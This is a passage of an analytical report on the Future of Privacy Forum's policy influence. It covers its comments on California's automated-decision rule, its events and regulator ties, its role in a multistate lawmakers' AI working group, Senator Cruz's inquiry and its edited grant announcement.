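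Privacy and consumer groups objected when the agency published the narrower version. EPIC (2025) wanted the rule to cover tools that "assist or replace" human decisions, and Consumer Reports (2025) said the revision left many Californians unprotected. The agency made no further substantive changes. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*), and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

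FPF's position was therefore more moderate than the outcome, but all ten of its recommendations were to clarify, narrow or soften duties on businesses. FPF did not ask for any additional consumer protections. It noted in a footnote that the comments did not necessarily reflect its supporters' views, but many supporters would have had little reason to disagree with these recommendations.

### Events

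FPF's members can attend some of its events on better terms than outsiders. They had free entry to the tenth Brussels Privacy Symposium in October 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2026* page offered civil society groups, academics and public authorities one free ticket each while supplies lasted, and tickets cost €250 after that. The symposium's title, "The Next Decade of Data Protection: Retreat or Reinvention?", was topical because the European Commission is revising the EU's digital laws.

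FPF brings academic research to officials through an annual award, Privacy Papers for Policymakers. FPF staff choose the winners, who present their work. FPF's *16th Annual Privacy Papers for Policymakers* programme for March 2026 included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will unfold over decades. It also included an experiment in which researchers built manipulative designs into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site and asked people to protect their data as well as they could. Many still gave data away, and the researchers took this as support for legislation.

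So FPF does not give the award only to papers whose conclusions companies like. Another winning paper accused AI developers of exploiting the gap between privacy and copyright law. Companies still have a prominent place in the discussion, with employees of Salesforce, Anthropic, Grindr and Dun & Bradstreet responding to four of the seven papers.

### Standing with regulators

FPF's staff have testified before the US Congress and given it briefings, including one in 2023 on AI in the workplace. This is good evidence that lawmakers consider FPF knowledgeable, but not that they follow its advice, since committees routinely hear from witnesses who disagree with one another.

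The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) called itself a member of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body within NIST. More precisely, according to the Senate committee's letter, FPF joined the institute's consortium, through which outside organisations contributed to the institute's work. Membership gave FPF a chance to be heard, but it does not show that NIST adopted anything FPF proposed.

People have also moved from regulators to FPF, including the first heads of its Brussels and Singapore offices. The Center's council includes Lydia de la Torre, a former board member of the California agency, and Yeong Zee Kin, formerly of Singapore's media and data regulator. Such people know how agencies reach decisions and whom to call, so FPF is likely to have good access, but this does not show that their former colleagues give FPF's views special weight.

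In Europe, FPF's closest formal tie to a regulator is the council seat of Guido Scorza, whom FPF lists as a member of Italy's data protection authority. He shares the council with staff of Meta, Google and OpenAI, whose services are subject to the rules his authority enforces. The arrangement deserves some caution because it lets both sides talk outside formal proceedings. FPF's published material contains no sign that it has changed a decision in Italy.

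FPF's standing looks strongest in Asia, at least as an organiser. It arranged its second Japan Privacy Symposium, in Tokyo in November 2026, "in cooperation with" Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, according to an event notice on FPF's *Center for Artificial Intelligence* page. The symposium was timed to coincide with a meeting of privacy regulators from across the region. A regulator that lends its name to an event shows more trust than one that only sends a speaker. But the commission could endorse the symposium without accepting FPF's view of how Japan should regulate AI.

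## The state lawmakers' group on AI and the Senate inquiry

FPF ran the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a network in which state lawmakers learned about AI and compared plans for regulating it. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. FPF withdrew in February 2025, after critics accused it of using the group to spread heavy regulation, and in April the chairman of a Senate committee demanded its records.

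### How the group worked

The lawmakers had cooperated since 2022, according to an open letter that 62 of them, from 32 states, published through the IAPP in December 2024. In *Technology Federalism*, Kohler (2025) credits James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, with bringing them together. FPF handled administration and helped find speakers.

Maroney chaired an eleven-member steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and Maureen Mahoney, a deputy director of California's privacy agency. FPF was therefore in contact with a senior official at the agency while asking it to narrow its draft rule on automated decisions.

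The committee chose the topics. Some sessions were open to outside experts, and others only to lawmakers and their staff. Companies pay FPF partly to learn what governments are planning, so its presence at private meetings of lawmakers needed limits. FPF's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page set out two. Participants could not pass on what individuals had said, even to other FPF staff, and FPF's members had no contact with the group unless the committee invited one to speak as an expert.

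Outsiders could not easily check how well these limits worked. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, FPF refused to name any of the lawmakers outside the steering committee. FPF also had some influence over what the group heard. Experts who wanted to speak wrote to Tatiana Rice, then FPF's deputy director for US legislation, and FPF put their suggestions to the steering committee "as appropriate".

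### The four bills

The group did not adopt bills of its own, but its members could write model bills. In their open letter, they promised drafts by early January 2025. Four steering committee members sponsored the bills at the centre of the later dispute.

| Bill | Sponsor | Outcome by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Robert Rodriguez (Democrat) | Became law in May 2024; legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 |
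| Connecticut SB 2 | James Maroney (Democrat) | Passed the state senate in 2024 and 2025, but not the house |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Michelle Maldonado (Democrat) | Passed the legislature; Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 |
| Texas HB 1709 | Giovanni Capriglione (Republican) | Capriglione replaced it with a much narrower bill, which became law in June 2025 and took effect in January 2026 |

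All four bills were meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful or unfair differences in treatment caused by an automated system. They applied mainly to AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home. Like FPF's code on AI in hiring, they divided duties between developers and deployers.

Suppose a bank buys software to screen loan applicants. Under the Colorado law as passed, the software company had to tell the bank what data it had trained the system on and what it had done to prevent discrimination. The bank had to run a risk management programme and tell applicants it was using AI. An applicant the bank turned down could ask for an explanation, correct wrong information and appeal to a person. Both companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

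"Substantial factor" was the hardest term to define. If an employer asks ChatGPT to sort CVs and then chooses whom to interview from the top of the list, the employer makes the decision, but the software has shaped it. A Colorado task force spent months on the law after it passed and reported in January 2025 that there was still "firm disagreement" about the term.

Two Democratic governors also had doubts. Jared Polis of Colorado signed the law but warned that it could burden companies and add to inconsistent rules across states. Ned Lamont of Connecticut, persuaded by industry opponents, threatened to veto SB 2, and his threat stopped the bill in 2024.

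Rice sent the Connecticut legislature a letter about SB 2 on FPF's behalf on 28 February 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee later cited the letter as evidence that members of the lawmakers' group were pursuing FPF's priorities. Testifying on a bill is more direct involvement than booking speakers for its sponsor. But organisations often testify without supporting or opposing a bill, so sending the letter does not show that FPF endorsed SB 2.

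### The dispute in early 2025

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Four days later Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Polonetsky on social media about FPF's role in promoting the state bills. Polonetsky answered that FPF was a "neutral facilitator", according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

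In February the policy writer Dean Ball made a more detailed case in Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*. Ball found that the bills shared wording with the EU's law. Virginia's bill, for example, exempted systems meant to "perform a narrow procedural task" or "improve the result of a previously completed human activity", and both phrases are in the European text. Ball also noted that nearly every lawmaker on the steering committee had introduced a bill of this kind, that FPF's staff had written "broadly supportive op-eds" about the bills, and that lawmakers had publicly thanked the staff. Ball thought it impossible to say who had led the work, but found it hard to believe that FPF had been entirely neutral.

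Joe Lonsdale was less cautious in the Fox News op-ed where he counted FPF's federal money. He wrote that nonprofits such as FPF were "busy drafting state bills mirroring President Joe Biden's agenda", but cited no draft by FPF and quoted nobody who had seen one. He also pointed out that FPF had removed a reference to Biden's order from its website.

Polonetsky replied in a Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) statement on 25 February that FPF had "neither sought nor received grant support" for the group or for any other work on state legislation. He said FPF had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He also said FPF was not trying to bring European-style regulation to the states and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States. Polonetsky announced that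 FPF would stop supporting the group so that "misperceptions" about it would not damage FPF's other work.

On 7 April Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Polonetsky a letter asking for answers by 21 April. Cruz wanted the names of FPF's registered lobbyists and of everyone there who had worked with the lawmakers' group or on two federal grants. He also asked for a list of every meeting on AI that FPF had organised or joined since January 2024, with the participants' names. Another list was to cover every document or web page FPF had changed since election day. Full compliance would have revealed which lawmakers attended the group's private sessions.

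Maroney defended FPF later that month in Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*. He said FPF had been "purely providing administrative support" and called it a shame that a bipartisan effort to hear from experts had come under attack.

### Convening, drafting and endorsing

The critics often did not distinguish between convening the lawmakers and drafting their bills. FPF plainly convened the lawmakers, but the evidence that it drafted their bills is much weaker and rests mostly on how similar the bills were.

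The lawmakers' own cooperation could explain that. Colorado's sponsors used Connecticut's SB 2 as a template, according to Kohler, and the group's members wanted their states' laws to be similar and had announced that they would circulate model bills. The European wording is good evidence that parts of the bills came from EU law, but that law is public and anyone could have copied it. FPF's Brussels office gave it the expertise to do so, but this does not show that it did.

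Maroney's description understates the Future of Privacy Forum's role, though. In a 2024 report on state AI bills, FPF wrote that it had helped convene the group and "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals", which sounds like advice on the content of bills. Such advice can shape a bill considerably even if the adviser never writes a clause, and FPF has not published what it told each sponsor.

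The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* called FPF a "key player" in creating the Texas bill. Neither this press release nor Cruz's letter gives any evidence that FPF helped write it. But Polonetsky's claim that FPF had no role at all is also too strong. Capriglione was on the group's steering committee, and FPF was running the group in late January 2025, when it heard a presentation on the Texas and Connecticut bills from a fellow at the privacy group EPIC. Most likely, FPF did not draft the Texas bill but did help to organise a discussion of it.

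FPF did not formally support any of the four bills. Cruz wrote that it had "advocated for new state laws" on AI bias, citing a recorded talk by Rice and FPF's response to the Federal Election Commission on AI in political advertising. The talk is at least relevant, but the response had nothing to do with state law. The op-eds that Ball mentioned are better evidence, because staff can help a bill by writing favourably about it even if their organisation never endorses it.

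### The complaint that the bills were too weak

Consumer groups disliked the bills for nearly the opposite reason. They objected that a company could escape the requirements through "sufficient human review", which they feared would let an employee approve whatever the system recommended. They also wanted people to be able to sue. Fortune (2024) reported that companies offered the bills tentative support but resisted this kind of accountability.

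EPIC made the same case in its presentation to the group. According to EPIC (2025), its fellow urged lawmakers to ban algorithmic discrimination, use broad definitions without loopholes and let individuals sue. This supports FPF's claim that the group heard a range of views, at least in that session, but it does not show that the lawmakers gave those views much weight.

A law can be expensive to comply with and still protect people poorly, so the fact that both sides were unhappy doesn't show that FPF was neutral. The two complaints also overlap more than they seem to. Lonsdale argued that large companies would benefit because they could afford the paperwork, unlike smaller rivals. Consumer groups thought that companies would find the duties too easy to avoid.

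Both sides could cite Workday, a co-author of FPF's hiring code, which backed the lawmakers' efforts while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its hiring software. Its support suggests at least one large FPF partner found this kind of law acceptable. Industry as a whole did not, or Lamont would have had less reason to threaten a veto. The bills therefore look like a compromise that some large companies could accept, the kind of outcome FPF usually favoured.

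### The federal grants

Cruz's most serious charge was that FPF had used federal grant money to lobby for state laws. The committee stated this as fact in the first sentence of its press release. In his letter, Cruz only wondered "to what extent" the grants had influenced FPF's state work.

The two grants, from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, pay for a network of researchers, companies and regulators that studies privacy-enhancing technologies. These are ways to analyse or share data while revealing less about the people in it. One of the network's case studies covers using encrypted data to prevent cross-border financial fraud. Federal money also funded other work, such as FPF's share of SafeInsights, an education research project it joined in May 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

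The grants did have a link to Biden's AI policy. The NSF announced that the network fulfilled a mandate in the president's executive order and would give priority to technologies that federal agencies needed for "the equitable use of AI". FPF launched the network in July 2024 with an online meeting and a discussion with officials at the White House complex, according to its *FPF Launches Effort to Advance Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2024). But neither the NSF's announcement nor FPF's mentions state legislation.

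The dates also count against the charge. The Department of Energy (2024) announced the grants on 26 February, two days before Rice sent Connecticut the letter on SB 2, and the lawmakers had been cooperating since 2022. So the grants are very unlikely to have paid for the bill that became the template for Colorado's.

The grants could still have helped indirectly. A grant that covers part of an employee's salary frees money for other work, and only FPF's accounts would show whether anyone charged time on state bills to the grants. The public descriptions are consistent with Polonetsky's denial but don't prove it. If the denial is right, FPF paid for the lawmakers' group out of its other income, most of which comes from companies.

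### The retitled press release

FPF did rewrite its announcement of the grants, as alleged. An archived copy of an FPF web listing shows the original title, *FPF Awarded NSF and DOE Grants to Advance White House Executive Order*. The release is now titled *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, which doesn't mention the White House.

Some of the text changed too. In the first paragraph, "socially beneficial" data sharing became "beneficial" data sharing. According to Cruz, the original also referred to "marginalized and vulnerable groups" and praised "equity principles". Neither phrase is in the current version.

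In the NSF's announcement, NSF official Dilma DaSilva hoped that people would "benefit equitably" from data sharing. FPF's current release quotes the same sentence without "equitably". FPF probably removed the word when it made the other changes, though it may have used a slightly different version from the start. If FPF did remove it, it changed a named official's words inside quotation marks, which is harder to defend than changing a headline.

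Cruz's letter links to a copy of the release archived on 8 December 2024, which has the old title, and Lonsdale noticed the change by mid-February. FPF therefore edited the release in the roughly ten weeks between those dates. Trump issued his orders of 20 January during that period, one of which required agencies to end "equity-related" grants. The timing fits Cruz's suspicion that FPF was distancing itself from Biden's policy, and protecting the grants would have been an obvious motive. Polonetsky's statement of 25 February did not mention the edits.

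Cruz's word "erase" is too strong for what FPF did across its website. In March 2026, FPF's page *Connecting Experts to Make Privacy-Enhancing Tech and AI Work for Everyone* still described the White House meeting as a discussion of how to use these technologies "ethically, equitably" and responsibly. In June 2026, the network's page still mentioned "marginalized and vulnerable groups". FPF changed its most prominent announcement but left similar language elsewhere, and the NSF's announcement kept the link to Biden's order. The edits look to me like a hurried attempt to avoid attention, and they made a fairly ordinary research grant seem more suspicious than it was.

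### What happened next

FPF does not appear to have published a reply to Cruz, and the committee does not appear to have announced any findings. The grants seem to have continued. In June 2026, FPF still listed both as current and expected the network to run until June 2027, which matches the three years it planned at the launch.

Maroney said in April 2025 that the lawmakers' group was "on pause" and would continue with a new organiser. That September, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first meeting of a State AI Policy Forum, which fills the same role whether or not Maroney's group formally moved there. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) described a very similar arrangement, with private sessions, a steering committee of state legislators and a "neutral venue". The main difference is that Princeton planned a council of academics to advise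 the forum, whereas FPF has corporate members. Kshirsagar did not call the forum a successor to FPF's group, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described the forum as a new group that would give legislators "a fresh start".

FPF still works on state AI bills, mostly by publishing analysis. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that lawmakers had moved away from broad frameworks in 2025 and towards narrower bills that mainly require transparency. *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracks what happened to 210 bills affecting industry. Rice, who had been the contact for the lawmakers' group, was by then FPF's senior director for US legislation, so FPF kept its expertise on state law after giving up the group.

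The national debate has since turned to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Two attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed in Congress by April 2026, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), and the Trump administration was still citing Colorado's law as a reason to try again. Center Forward (2026) noted that many companies also complain that rules differ from state to state.

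FPF shares the worry about a patchwork of state laws. In the February 2025 statement, Polonetsky defended the lawmakers' group as a way to prevent one, especially without "a federal standard". But the group was trying to make state laws more alike, while preemption would stop states from enforcing some of them. FPF does not appear to have taken a public position on preemption since then. Its support for a federal standard leaves open whether states could add stronger protections, which is the issue that divides companies from consumer groups.
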